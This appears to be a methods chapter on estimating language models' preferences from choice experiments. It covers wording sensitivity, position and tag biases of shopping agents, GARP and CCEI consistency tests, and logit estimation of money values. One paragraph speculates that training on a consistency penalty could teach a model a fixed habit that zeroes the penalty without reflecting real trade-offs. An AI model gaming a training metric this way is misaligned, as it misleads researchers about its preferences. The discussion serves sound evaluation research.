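Repeating a prompt gives a more precise estimate of the model's choices for that exact wording, but it doesn't show whether those choices would change if the prompt said "is priced at" instead of "costs".

*When Stability Fails* (2026) shows that a model can answer the same prompt consistently but change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Models ranked 20 genes from a fixed table of data, under two prompts with nearly the same meaning. Each prompt produced very similar lists across runs, but for some models the lists from the two prompts had few genes in common.

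Mohammadi's audit is the most thorough test of wording in choices between bundles. He first posted the method in March 2024 and has since rewritten the paper around four open-weight models from 2026: Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 12B. Each model answered with a single letter, without written reasoning, so Mohammadi could read the probability of each letter directly, without sampling error.

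The simplest tests add characters to the flight question without changing any words. Four zero-width spaces, which are invisible on screen, raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, and a fifth lowered it to exactly 0.500. Five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593.

Mohammadi chose these two cases as illustrations, and the effect in the first is smaller than the flipped answer suggests. The invisible characters shifted Muse Glimmer's log-odds by about 0.38, while raising the cheaper flight's price by $150 shifted them by 3.25. The more likely answer flipped only because the model was close to indifferent to begin with. Log-odds can also shift a lot without changing the answer. As the number of blank lines in the prompt varied, Gemma 4 31B's log-odds ranged over 5.19, but it never gave the cheaper flight more than one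 chance in a thousand. A researcher who recorded only the letters it chose would have seen no change.

### Dividing the credit among edits

Changing one detail at a time shows that the wording matters, but not how much each detail contributes to a combined change, because one detail's effect often depends on the others.

For Muse Glimmer, the $150 price rise lowered the log-odds of choosing flight A by 3.25 under the original wording and by 2.50 after ten small edits to the wording and layout. The edits alone raised the log-odds by about 0.50, so the edits and the price rise together lowered them by 2.00. How much each change contributes to that total depends on which is made first. If the price changes first, it lowers the log-odds by 3.25 and the edits then raise them by 1.25. If the edits come first, they raise the log-odds by 0.50 and the price rise then lowers them by 2.50.

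The *Shapley value*, a rule from cooperative game theory, settles this by averaging each change's effect over the possible orders. Here the average effect is −2.875 for the price and +0.875 for the edits, which add up to −2.00. The same method works when each of the ten edits is treated as a separate change. With the price, that makes eleven changes, which have almost 40 million possible orders but produce only 2¹¹ = 2,048 different prompts, and Mohammadi ran all of them.

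Mohammadi calls this the *edit game*. The ten edits include replacing "Flight" with "Option", replacing "Answer with a single letter" with "Reply with one letter", changing the comma after each price to a semicolon, and putting both flights on one line. Mohammadi left out two other candidate edits, including replacing "do you prefer" with "would you choose", because a reader could argue that they changed the meaning.

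For Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten edits together received more credit than the price change on half of the sixteen flight questions. For the two Gemma models, the price change received more credit than all ten edits combined on three quarters of the questions.

That comparison adds up the size of each edit's credit and ignores its direction. On the example question, the sizes of Muse Glimmer's ten edits add up to 1.16, more than twice their joint effect of 0.50, because some pushed toward A and others toward B. A longer list of edits would also have produced a larger total. Individual edits had small effects on flights, with a median credit between 0.03 and 0.68 log-odds, depending on the edit and the model, compared with 1.51 to 9.74 for the price.

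An average can also hide an edit whose effect changes sign depending on which other edits are present. Putting both flights on one line raised Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing A by 0.38 when it was the only edit and lowered them by 0.38 when it was added last. Its Shapley value, the average over orderings, was −0.08. Mohammadi therefore reports each edit's effect alone, its effect when added last, and the average.

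### Dividing the credit among words

The *word game* uses the same rule to divide the answer to a single prompt among the prompt's pieces. The flight question has 49 pieces, including line breaks, with each price or travel time and its unit counted as one piece. The game starts with underscores in place of the words, then restores the pieces one at a time in random order and records how much each one changes the log-odds. Mohammadi averaged these changes over 1,000 random orders.

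The *attribute share* is the fraction of total credit, ignoring direction, that goes to the two prices and two travel times. Its median over the sixteen flight questions ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. On the example question, the most influential piece of Muse Glimmer's prompt was the "B." at the end of "Answer with a single letter, A or B."

The same paper also contains good evidence that the flights' attributes have a substantial effect on the models' choices. Ten of the sixteen questions are dominance pairs, and every model chose the better flight in all ten, with a probability above 0.9.

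The share is low partly because the Shapley value averages a piece's effect over incomplete versions of the prompt, including some with few other words, where a lone price or travel time means little. Removing any one of the four attribute values from Muse Glimmer's full question moved the log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, but their Shapley values were between 0.03 and 0.37 in size. The $350 fare had a Shapley value of −0.03, slightly in favour of flight B, although in the full prompt it moved the log-odds toward flight A by 1.50.

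The share also depends on how the researcher divides the prompt. If all 49 pieces had equal influence, the four values would get 8.2% of the credit. The four values' median share for Qwen was 19.1% with 49 pieces, 40.8% when Mohammadi grouped the words into ten phrases, and 64.7% when everything except the four values counted as one piece. Using blanks or random tokens instead of underscores made less difference, with medians between 19.4% and 24.6%.

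More basically, the share doesn't measure how much weight the model gives to price, because a choice experiment compares a $200 flight with a $350 flight, not with an underscore. If the instruction pushes every answer toward B by the same amount, whatever the prices, it gets a lot of credit in the word game but doesn't change the estimated weights. Presentation distorts the weights only when it changes how strongly the model responds to the attributes.

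Mohammadi tests this more directly in an appendix. For each of the 1,024 wordings that the ten edits can produce, Mohammadi fits weights on price and time to the answers to the sixteen flight questions, then divides the time weight by the price weight to get a value of time in dollars per hour.

| Model | Median attribute share | Value of an hour, original wording | Range over 1,024 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
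| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | $50.94 | $44.09 to $56.51 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | $50.83 | $45.24 to $59.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | $54.59 | $49.78 to $64.54 |
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | $60.85 | $46.95 to $85.52 |

For three of the models, the value of an hour varies much less across wordings than the attribute shares would suggest. One reason is that if a wording weakens the response to price and to time in the same proportion, their ratio doesn't change. The exception is Muse Glimmer, whose value for an hour nearly doubles between the wording that gives the lowest figure and the one that gives the highest. In the hotel questions, the value it places on being a mile closer to the centre varies even more, from $11.45 to $29.47.

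The steady figures also need some caution, because a model that only counted how many attributes each flight wins on would appear to value time at exactly $50 an hour. That is the $150 difference in fares divided by the three-hour difference in travel times. Three of the four models are within $5 of it. Mohammadi points out that the design doesn't force this result, but only questions with other price gaps can show whether a model is valuing each hour or counting attributes.

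The audit therefore shows that wording can decide close choices and can change the estimated weights, much more in some models than in others. It doesn't show that attributes have little effect. It covers only short questions with two attributes, and only models small enough to run on one researcher's hardware, with their reasoning switched off. How much the largest models depend on wording after reasoning at length is still unknown, but the same method could test it by sampling many responses to each prompt.

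### The effect of "only" in 1,024 wordings

Some changes to a prompt are supposed to affect the answer. Shops write "only $200" to make a price look small, and several studies report that language models respond to framing much as people do. Mohammadi tested whether the phrase or the sentence around it causes such an effect.

Under the original wording, adding "only" before the $200 fare raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible characters had an effect of exactly the same size, even though the effect of "only" looks like textbook framing. Mohammadi then added the word to all 1,024 versions of the question. It lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 429 versions, raised it in 347, and left it unchanged in 248, including the original wording with "is priced at" in place of "costs".

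Other framing effects were consistent in the same test. Adding "only" lowered Gemma 4 31B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings, the opposite of the word's intended effect in advertising. Writing "as much as" before the $350 fare lowered Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight in every wording and raised Qwen's in 988. At least for this pair of flights, these effects depend on the phrase and the model, not on the surrounding wording. Testing only one wording could not have distinguished them from the unstable effect.

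The effect of a persona can be compared with the effect of wording in the same way. Describing the traveller as a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices cut the value Gemma 4 31B placed on an hour from about $51 to about $25, well below the lowest figure that any rewording produced. This drop is much larger than the noise from wording, so it is a response to the information about the traveller.

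### Position, tags and descriptions in a mock store

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store that shows eight products in two rows of four. A shopping agent receives a screenshot, with instructions to buy something suitable for a typical person, and picks one product. For each of eight product categories, the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions at random. They also varied prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products a tag such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the products were placed at random, any advantage of the top row must come from its position.

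All three models in the October 2025 version of the study favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 strongly preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time, and about five times as often if that product were in the second or third column of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, being in the top row offset roughly a doubling of the price.

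An agent might have a reason to favor certain positions, since real shops often put their most relevant products first. But telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect. Position also still mattered when the agents received the products as a plain text list, so the effect didn't come from reading a screenshot. The direction of the bias can change between versions of a model. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the preference switched from the bottom row to the top. In the latest version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues describe the agents' preferences as unstable, even though demand often concentrates on a few products.

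Tags are harder to classify. The table shows how each tag changes the chance that an agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Model | With "Sponsored" | With "Overall Pick" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

A store's endorsement could be real information about quality, so an agent that responds to an "Overall Pick" tag may be behaving sensibly. A researcher who wants to measure how much weight the agent gives price should treat such tags as attributes, vary them independently of price, and estimate their weights too.

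In a third experiment, Allouah and colleagues had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. They compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it, using the same shuffled layouts. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but a few had large ones, up to 23.6 points for a phone cover. The rewriting model could choose which features to mention, so these gains may come partly from new facts rather than wording. In the hotel study, the estimated value of one attribute also rose when its description was longer.

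For estimating weights, the shuffling matters more than the size of any of these biases. Because it keeps position unrelated to price, GPT-4.1's tendency to choose the option in the top left corner can't be mistaken for a preference for low prices, and the fitted model can include a separate weight for position.

### A protocol for wording

The first step is to vary order and labels independently. Mohammadi's first flight is always "A", so if a model favors A when the two flights are identical, the cause could be the letter or the position. Four versions of each question separate these causes by showing each flight in both positions and under both labels in each position. The order of the letters in the instruction should also vary, because Muse Glimmer put so much weight on the final "B". Averaging the log-odds over all versions cancels any constant bias. A few questions with two identical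 flights measure the bias directly, because the log-odds would be zero without it.

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) suggests another check. It has models compare pairs of numerical facts, asking first for the larger quantity and then for the smaller. With flights, the prompts would ask which one the traveller should choose and then which one the traveller should turn down. A model that answers "B" both times is either responding to the letter or not taking the change of question into account.

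The next step is to vary the wording, because there is little sign that any one wording is good enough to use alone. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that ask models to grade answers, and coded them for features such as length, syntax and the role given to the model. No feature consistently increased agreement between models. Grading is a different task from choosing, but the result gives researchers no reason to trust a favourite phrasing.

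It is better to treat the wordings as a random sample. The researcher writes a set of edits that preserve the meaning, has someone else confirm this, and draws combinations of the edits at random. The edits should differ in more than punctuation. When Mohammadi had Gemma 4 31B write a second set of edits, only one of those left after exclusions differed from the handwritten set. The researcher should then test every sampled wording on the full set of bundles, to get a separate estimate of the value of an hour from each.

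Suppose those estimates have a standard deviation of σ across wordings, and that the estimate from one wording has a sampling error of s. The average over W wordings then has a standard error of

√((σ² + s²) / W)

The value Muse Glimmer placed on an hour had a standard deviation, σ, of about $10 across 64 changes of format. If the sampling error for each wording, s, is $5, averaging over ten wordings gives a standard error of $3.50. Using the same total number of answers on one wording would cut s to $1.60 but leave σ at $10, for a standard error of $10.10. The researcher would report a sampling error of $1.60, about a sixth of the true uncertainty about the model's average over wordings.

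Both numbers belong in the results. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) reports similar figures for simulated participants in psychology experiments. Rewording a prompt moved the score by up to 13.3 percentage points, and switching between four designs for the simulated participant moved it further in every comparison. The paper tested only three wordings, so its range for rewording is probably too narrow. A company that has already settled on one prompt needs the estimate for that prompt rather than the average over wordings. Other readers can use σ to judge how far the figure for their prompt may be from the average.

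A model's scores can vary even when the text is identical. Qwen's log-odds for the same prompt differed by up to 0.25 depending on which other prompts the software processed in the same batch. Researchers should therefore score some unchanged prompts in different batches before attributing a small shift to the wording.

The last step is to fix the stopping rule before collecting any answers. A researcher who keeps rewriting the question until "only" has the expected effect will eventually find a wording that produces it. Mohammadi calls this practice *prompt hacking*. A workable rule is to use at least ten wordings, then stop when the standard error of the average falls below $3 or after 40 wordings, whichever comes first. With the figures above, that takes 14 wordings. Because the rule depends only on precision, the researcher can't stop early just because the result looks right.

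Researchers should also state in the plan what would count as failure. They might accept a claim about the value of an hour only if it holds in 95% of the wordings. For Muse Glimmer, the claim that an hour is worth more than $45 holds in all 1,024 wordings, while the claim that it is worth more than $62 fails in at least half. If a claim fails, researchers can use the edit game to find which edits are responsible. With ten edits and a price change, this takes about 2,000 prompts per question. The word game takes about 50,000 and is rarely worth running for this purpose, since a low attribute share wouldn't show that the weights are wrong.

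## Testing whether the choices are consistent enough to have weights

Statistical software will return a value for an hour of flight time from any set of answers, even contradictory ones. Before estimating weights, a researcher should check whether any utility function could have produced the choices. Economists have a test for this that assumes very little about the function's form.

### Two orders that contradict each other

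Suppose a model orders coffee and sandwiches for two meetings and must spend exactly $100 each time. On Monday a coffee costs $1 and a sandwich costs $2, and the model orders 20 coffees and 40 sandwiches, or (20, 40) for short. On Tuesday the prices swap, and it orders (40, 20).

On Monday, Tuesday's order of (40, 20) would have cost $80. The model could have bought it and spent the other $20 on more coffee, but it chose (20, 40). On Tuesday, (20, 40) would have cost $80, but the model chose (40, 20). If more is better, each order must have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible.

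A bundle is *directly revealed preferred* to another if the model chose it when the other cost the same or less. If the other cost less, the preference is strict. A bundle is *indirectly revealed preferred* to another if a chain of direct comparisons leads from the first to the second. Choices violate GARP if one bundle is revealed preferred to another, directly or indirectly, while the second is directly and strictly revealed preferred to the first.

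With two goods, every violation includes a contradictory pair like the one above. With three goods, a contradiction can exist only in the chain. In the next example the model has $13 a day for coffee, sandwiches and fruit:

| Day | Prices | Order | Cost of Monday's order | Cost of Tuesday's order | Cost of Wednesday's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 3) | $13 | $11 | $18 |
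| Tuesday | (3, 1, 2) | (3, 4, 0) | $18 | $13 | $11 |
| Wednesday | (2, 3, 1) | (0, 3, 4) | $11 | $18 | $13 |

No two of these orders contradict each other. For example, the model passed over Tuesday's order on Monday, but on Tuesday it couldn't afford Monday's. Together, though, the three choices form a cycle, because the model chose Monday's order over Tuesday's, Tuesday's over Wednesday's, and Wednesday's over Monday's.

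### What Afriat's theorem guarantees

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets satisfy GARP exactly when some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them all. A function fits if it ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as every other bundle the chooser could afford.

The proof uses two numbers for each round. One, u, is the utility of the chosen bundle, and the other, λ, is the utility of an extra dollar in that round, which must be positive. For every pair of rounds s and t, they must satisfy

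u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of bundle s − cost of bundle t, both at round t's prices)

In words, bundle s can't be better than bundle t by more than its extra cost is worth. For the (20, 40) and (40, 20) orders, the difference in cost is −$20 in both rounds. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −20 × (λ₁ + λ₂), which no positive λ₁ and λ₂ can satisfy.

Now suppose the model orders (60, 20) on Monday and (20, 60) on Tuesday. Each order costs $100 on the day the model chooses it and $140 on the other day. The contradiction disappears, because the alternative was more expensive each day and so the choices don't show that the model prefers either order. Setting both utilities to 0 and both values of λ to 1 satisfies the inequalities.

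The theorem holds in both directions, so once a set of choices satisfies GARP, no further test of the same choices can show that they don't come from maximizing a utility function. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases a proposal for evaluating language models on this equivalence.

But the theorem doesn't identify a unique utility function. If x is the number of coffees and y the number of sandwiches, the orders (60, 20) and (20, 60) fit both a chooser whose utility is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y and one whose utility is x^0.37 + y^0.37. The first chooser would prefer 100 coffees and no sandwiches to 30 of each (a utility of 100 versus 90), while the second would prefer 30 of each (7.0 versus 5.5). More rounds with other prices would reduce the range of functions that fit.

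Passing GARP also doesn't mean that the model has constant weights. The rate at which it trades coffee for sandwiches may differ at every bundle, so additivity and constant weights need separate tests. The theorem further assumes that more is better. Without that assumption, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any choices. A model that was indifferent between all bundles and picked at random would usually fail GARP, even though its choices contradicted no preference.

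### Measuring the size of a contradiction

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, while Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious a failure is. The index counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the chooser spent. Lowering e leaves fewer comparisons that could contradict each other, and the CCEI is the highest e at which no contradictions remain.

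In the first example, each rejected order would have cost $80 out of $100, so neither comparison counts once e falls below 0.80, and the CCEI is 0.80. For the three-good cycle, the CCEI is 11/13, or about 0.85. A CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above every bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

The worst contradiction sets the score, so one mistake in 25 answers can lower it a lot. It is therefore useful to report the Houtman-Maks index as well, which is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other. Another measure is how much money a trader could extract from the model. A trader could buy (40, 20) for $80 at Monday's prices and sell it to the model for $100 at Tuesday's, then buy (20, 40) for $80 at Tuesday's prices and sell it to the model for $100 at Monday's. The trader would make $40 on sales of $200, or 20%.

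The CCEI can be 1 even when choices violate GARP, if a chosen bundle lies where two budget lines cross. Suppose the model orders (20, 40) on Monday and 33⅓ of each on Tuesday. Tuesday's order would have cost exactly $100 on Monday, so the choices violate GARP. But even the slightest reduction in e removes that comparison, so the CCEI is still 1. Andrews proves that such ties have zero probability if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range, the model spends its whole budget, and each choice depends only on that round's prices and budget. The last condition is another reason to start a new conversation for each round.

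### Tests that random choosers pass

A perfect score is weak evidence of consistency if almost any behaviour would produce one. In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking for this by simulating choosers who pick at random from each budget line. The share of these choosers who violate GARP is the *power* of the test.

The two-day test has low power, because a random chooser fails it only one time in nine. On Monday the model can order anything from 0 to 50 sandwiches and spend the rest of its money on coffee. The same order would leave money to spare on Tuesday only if it includes more than 33⅓ sandwiches, which happens a third of the time when the choice is random. The same holds for Tuesday's order at Monday's prices. A contradiction needs both, so the chance of one is a ninth, and random choosers who avoid it pass with a CCEI of 1.

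Some pairs of budgets can't reveal inconsistent choices. If coffee and sandwiches both get cheaper on Tuesday, Monday's line lies entirely inside Tuesday's, and no pair of orders can contradict each other. Lines that cross close to one end are almost as uninformative. A good design has many lines that cross near the middle. The researcher should also report the CCEI of random choosers next to the model's.

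### Consistency in pairwise choices

The model chooses between two flights at a time, so the version of GARP used for budget lines doesn't apply directly, but there are similar checks. The simplest is to count how often the model picks the worse flight in the 19 dominance pairs of the eight-flight design.

The next check is for cycles, in which the model takes flight A over B, B over C, and C over A. Eight flights make 56 groups of three. For each group, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a model that chose at random between each pair would produce 14 cycles on average. If a model answers all 28 pairs without a cycle, its answers form a ranking, and some utility function fits them.

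Cycles can expose a model that only counts the attributes on which each flight wins, but not in the eight-flight design. With two levels per attribute, counting wins is the same as giving every attribute equal weight, which never produces a cycle. With three levels it can:

- flight A costs $200, takes 4 hours and gives no refund
- flight B costs $400, takes 2 hours and refunds half
- flight C costs $300, takes 6 hours and refunds everything

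Option B beats A on time and refund, C beats B on price and refund, and A beats C on price and time. If a model chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, no set of weights on the three attributes can explain all its choices.

Sampled answers complicate the check, since even a chooser with fixed weights and some logit noise will produce cycles. Given three flights with utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the invented model from the eight-flight example picks the first over the second, and the second over the third, 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. Sampling one answer per pair therefore gives a cycle in about 13% of attempts.

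The test works better on choice probabilities. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if the model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. Under the same conditions, the *strong* version requires the probability of picking A over C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. The invented model satisfies both, as does any logit model with fixed utilities.

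Published results on language models are mixed. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues, who found widespread violations of the standard axioms of choice, including transitivity, though models that used more reasoning did better. He also cites Mazeika and colleagues, who found that larger models were mostly coherent, and Ajayi and colleagues, who later ran stress tests and found substantial incoherence.

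### High scores, and the formats that lower them

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave the budget test to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In each of a run's 25 rounds, the model divided 100 points between two goods at a new exchange rate. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers did 100 runs for each pair and also recruited 347 people for comparison.

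They then changed the format in two ways. In one version, they replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit" and left the budgets the same. In the other, the model had to pick one of eleven bundles from the budget line.

| Choice | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | Mean CCEI, GPT-3.5 | Mean CCEI, people | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 95 of 100 | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
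| Time | 89 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self or stranger | 81 of 100 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 92 of 100 | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The test had plenty of power, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. The high scores in the original format are therefore evidence of consistency, but only in that format. Rewording the price lowered the score in every domain, and for money shared with a stranger it fell to 0.698. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

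GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models have lost some of this fragility. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and sharing tasks with four newer models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had mean scores of at least 0.994, and offering them 21 options instead of an open answer made no significant difference. But on the risk task, the options lowered the scores of the two small models, Llama 3.1 8B from 0.953 to 0.853 and Qwen2.5 7B from 0.980 to 0.902. Asking all 25 questions in one prompt lowered Qwen's score more, to 0.739.

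In the standard version of that experiment, each model could see its earlier rounds, so the high scores may come partly from models copying their previous answers. The experiment has no condition with separate conversations to rule this out.

### Role prompts

Wen (2025) reports in *Economic Rationality under Specialization* that a role in the prompt can leave a model's choices too erratic for any utility function to fit, rather than just changing which one fits. He instructed OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a basic agent, an economist or a biotechnology expert, and then ran the budget tasks. The mean CCEI was 0.916 for the basic agent, 0.298 for the economist and 0.127 for the biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialization conflicts with economic rationality.

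These numbers are hard to accept. To score about 0.127, an agent would have to make choices like spending its whole $100 on sandwiches when they cost $8 and coffee costs $1, then all of it on coffee when the prices swap. An expert's priorities don't obviously lead to such choices, but a misread exchange rate or a mistake in processing the answers easily could. The agents also have similar numbers of GARP violations, with 99 for the basic agent, 100 for the economist and 88 for the biotechnology expert. And Wen gives GPT-3.5's mean in the earlier experiment as 0.873, while Chen and colleagues reported at least 0.997.

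Wang, Yao and colleagues found no such effect. They tried 14 personas, including several occupations, on four models and two tasks, and the CCEI did not change significantly in any of the 112 comparisons. But in games about sharing, cooperation and risk, the same personas significantly changed the models' decisions in 35.7% of comparisons. A role can change what a model chooses without making its choices less consistent. This is why Andrews recommends keeping the same role throughout each batch of questions. Choices made as a mathematician and as a retailer may each fit a utility function, but there is no reason to expect one function to fit both.

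### Moral surveys with prices

The budget test can also be applied to opinions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave 39 models five moral statements, such as that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. A model could answer each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but the answers had to satisfy a budget. In one round, for example, the answers had to add up to 12 with the first counted twice:

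2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

To agree one point more with the first statement, the model then had to give up two points of agreement elsewhere. In other rounds, a different statement counted double, or some answers were counted down from 5, so the model had to give up disagreement instead. There were 160 such rounds. Because models often made arithmetic mistakes, Seror showed them 100 randomly drawn valid sets of answers and asked them to pick one.

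This design can force a consistent model to violate GARP, because its preferred answer may not be on the list. Seror therefore compared each model's CCEI with those of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Two models scored in the top 1% relative to their simulated choosers, seven in the top 5% and nine in the top 10%.

If all 39 models had picked at random, about two would have reached the top 5% by luck. Seven did, so some of the models were responding to the content. But we can't tell which of the seven got there by luck, and one of them is Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. For the other models, the test couldn't distinguish the answers from random picks. Several models chose "Option 1" in every round. Because the options were in random order, this amounts to picking at random, so an effect of presentation shows up as inconsistency.

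Even the seven had low scores in absolute terms, the lowest being 0.333. Seror still fitted utility functions to them, but warned that their GARP violations limit how the results can be interpreted. The most preferred answers were between 2.2 and 3.06, close to the middle of the scale. Seror interprets this as a largely neutral moral stance. Random picks would give much the same result, since the rounds cover the agreeing and disagreeing ends of the scale about equally.

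### Fixed rules get perfect scores

A model that always spends everything on the cheapest item never violates GARP. Neither does one that ignores price altogether:

| Rule | A utility function that fits it |
|---|---|
| Spend everything on the cheaper item | x + y |
| Spend half the money on each | x × y |
| Buy equal numbers of each | the smaller of x and y |
| Buy only sandwiches | y |

All four rules have a CCEI of 1. In the flight questions, "always take the cheapest" also produces no cycles, as long as the fares differ. So a perfect score doesn't show that the model weighed anything, let alone that it values cheap flights.

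Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They checked whether GPT-3.5 bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose, and found average rank correlations between −0.951 and −0.992. This rules out a model that buys only sandwiches or equal numbers of each good, but not one that writes "50 points, 50 points" in every round regardless of the prices. Fifty points buy fewer units when the price goes up, so that model would have a correlation of −1.

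GPT-3.5 didn't always split the points evenly, but it may still have followed a rule. The researchers fitted a utility function with two parameters, α for the relative weight of the two goods and ρ for how readily the chooser substitutes one for the other. Pooled over all runs, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 in every domain, and ρ was between 0.47 and 0.52. Dividing the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt would give 0.5 for both parameters, whatever the goods. The estimates for human subjects varied much more across domains, with ρ ranging from 0.33 for sharing to 0.98 for time. A chooser is unlikely to have the same preferences between meat and tomatoes as between itself and a stranger.

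The reworded prices partly test this guess. If the model still divided its points in proportion to the numbers shown, it would now buy equal quantities of both goods, and the correlation with price would be about zero. The correlations for risk (−0.05) and time (−0.12) fit this prediction, but those for sharing (0.27) and food (−0.50) do not.

The best reply to the objection is that consistency is a precondition for interpreting weights and was never meant to prove that a model has values. Chen and colleagues used it as a precondition. They estimated parameters for the original format, excluding runs with a CCEI below 0.95, but declined to estimate them for the reworded prices or the eleven options. Fitting the function to those choices would still have produced values of α and ρ, but they would not have described a stable trade-off.

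A model with fixed weights and some randomness in its answers will occasionally violate GARP. To check whether randomness explains a failure, the researcher can fit weights and a random term, simulate answers from them, and compare the simulated scores with the real one. If the real score is much lower, randomness of that size doesn't fully explain the failure. The researcher can then check which rounds contradict each other. Contradictions only at extreme prices suggest that the model has trouble with arithmetic, while contradictions between two wordings suggest that each wording has its own weights.

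Pooling the wordings also makes it harder for a fixed rule to pass the consistency test. Suppose the model has $100 and divides it in proportion to the numbers in the prompt. If coffee costs $1 and sandwiches $2, and the prompt gives units per dollar, the model orders about 67 coffees and 17 sandwiches. If the prices are $0.90 and $2.20, and the prompt gives dollars per unit, it orders about 32 of each. Either order would have cost about $97 at the other prices, so the model passed up each order when it could afford it. The two choices therefore contradict each other, although the rule is consistent within each wording.

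Andrews proposes counting such contradictions against the model by using 1 − CCEI as both an evaluation score and a training penalty, since researchers can compute it from the model's answers without human ratings. (He suggests similar penalties for stated probabilities and for choices under uncertainty, where beliefs and values both matter.) He reports no experiment, and he says that a coherent model may have a terrible utility function. Training on the penalty could also teach a model to spend half the money on each item however the question is worded, which brings the penalty to zero. A researcher who later estimated weights from that model would get very precise numbers, but they would describe a habit it had learned to avoid the penalty.

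## Estimating the weights and expressing them in money

Choices that pass the consistency tests fit at least one utility function, and usually many. To get weights from them, a researcher has to choose a form for the function and then find the weights that best reproduce the choices. Most studies of language models use the additive form from the flight example, with one weight per attribute, and a logit model to account for randomness in the choices.

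### From random utility to log-odds

In a random utility model, each flight's utility is a systematic part V plus a random term ε:

U_A = V_A + ε_A

U_B = V_B + ε_B

The chooser picks B when U_B is larger, which happens when ε_A is smaller than V_B − V_A + ε_B. How often that happens depends on the distribution of the random terms. The logit assumes that they are independent and follow the *Gumbel distribution*, a slightly lopsided bell curve in which

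P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−e^(−x))

Write D for the gap V_B − V_A, and suppose for a moment that ε_B has a known value z. The probability that B wins is then exp(−e^(−(D + z))). Since z varies, the next step is to average this over the Gumbel density of z, which is e^(−z) × exp(−e^(−z)). Substituting t = e^(−z) makes the average easy to calculate:

P(B) = ∫ exp(−t × (1 + e^(−D))) dt = 1 / (1 + e^(−D))

where t runs from zero to infinity. Dividing P(B) by P(A) gives e^D, so the log-odds of B are simply D. If B's systematic utility is higher by 1, the chooser picks B 73% of the time. For the flights, D is β_price times the difference in price plus β_time times the difference in hours.

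### Two weights from three questions

Suppose a researcher keeps flight A at $200 and five hours and reads a model's log-odds for three versions of flight B.

| Flight B | Log-odds of B | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| $350, 2 h | 0 | 0.50 |
| $320, 2 h | +0.30 | 0.57 |
| $350, 3 h | −0.50 | 0.38 |

Cutting B's price by $30 raises the log-odds by 0.30, so the weight is 0.01 per dollar. Adding an hour to B lowers them by 0.50, so the weight is 0.50 per hour. An hour is therefore worth 0.50 / 0.01 = $50. Both weights are negative in the utility function, but the signs cancel in the ratio. The zero in the first row is consistent with these weights, because B's extra $150 lowers the log-odds by 1.50 and the three hours it saves raise them by 1.50.

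Real studies ask many more questions than there are weights, and no set of weights fits every answer exactly. With sampled answers, researchers use *maximum likelihood*. For each candidate set of weights, they multiply together the probabilities it gives to the model's answers, and they keep the set with the highest product. With letter probabilities, they can instead regress the log-odds on the differences in price and hours.

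The uncertainty in the money value comes from both weights. If the standard error is 20% of the price weight and 10% of the time weight, and the two errors are independent, the standard error of their ratio is about 22%, or $11 on the $50 estimate.

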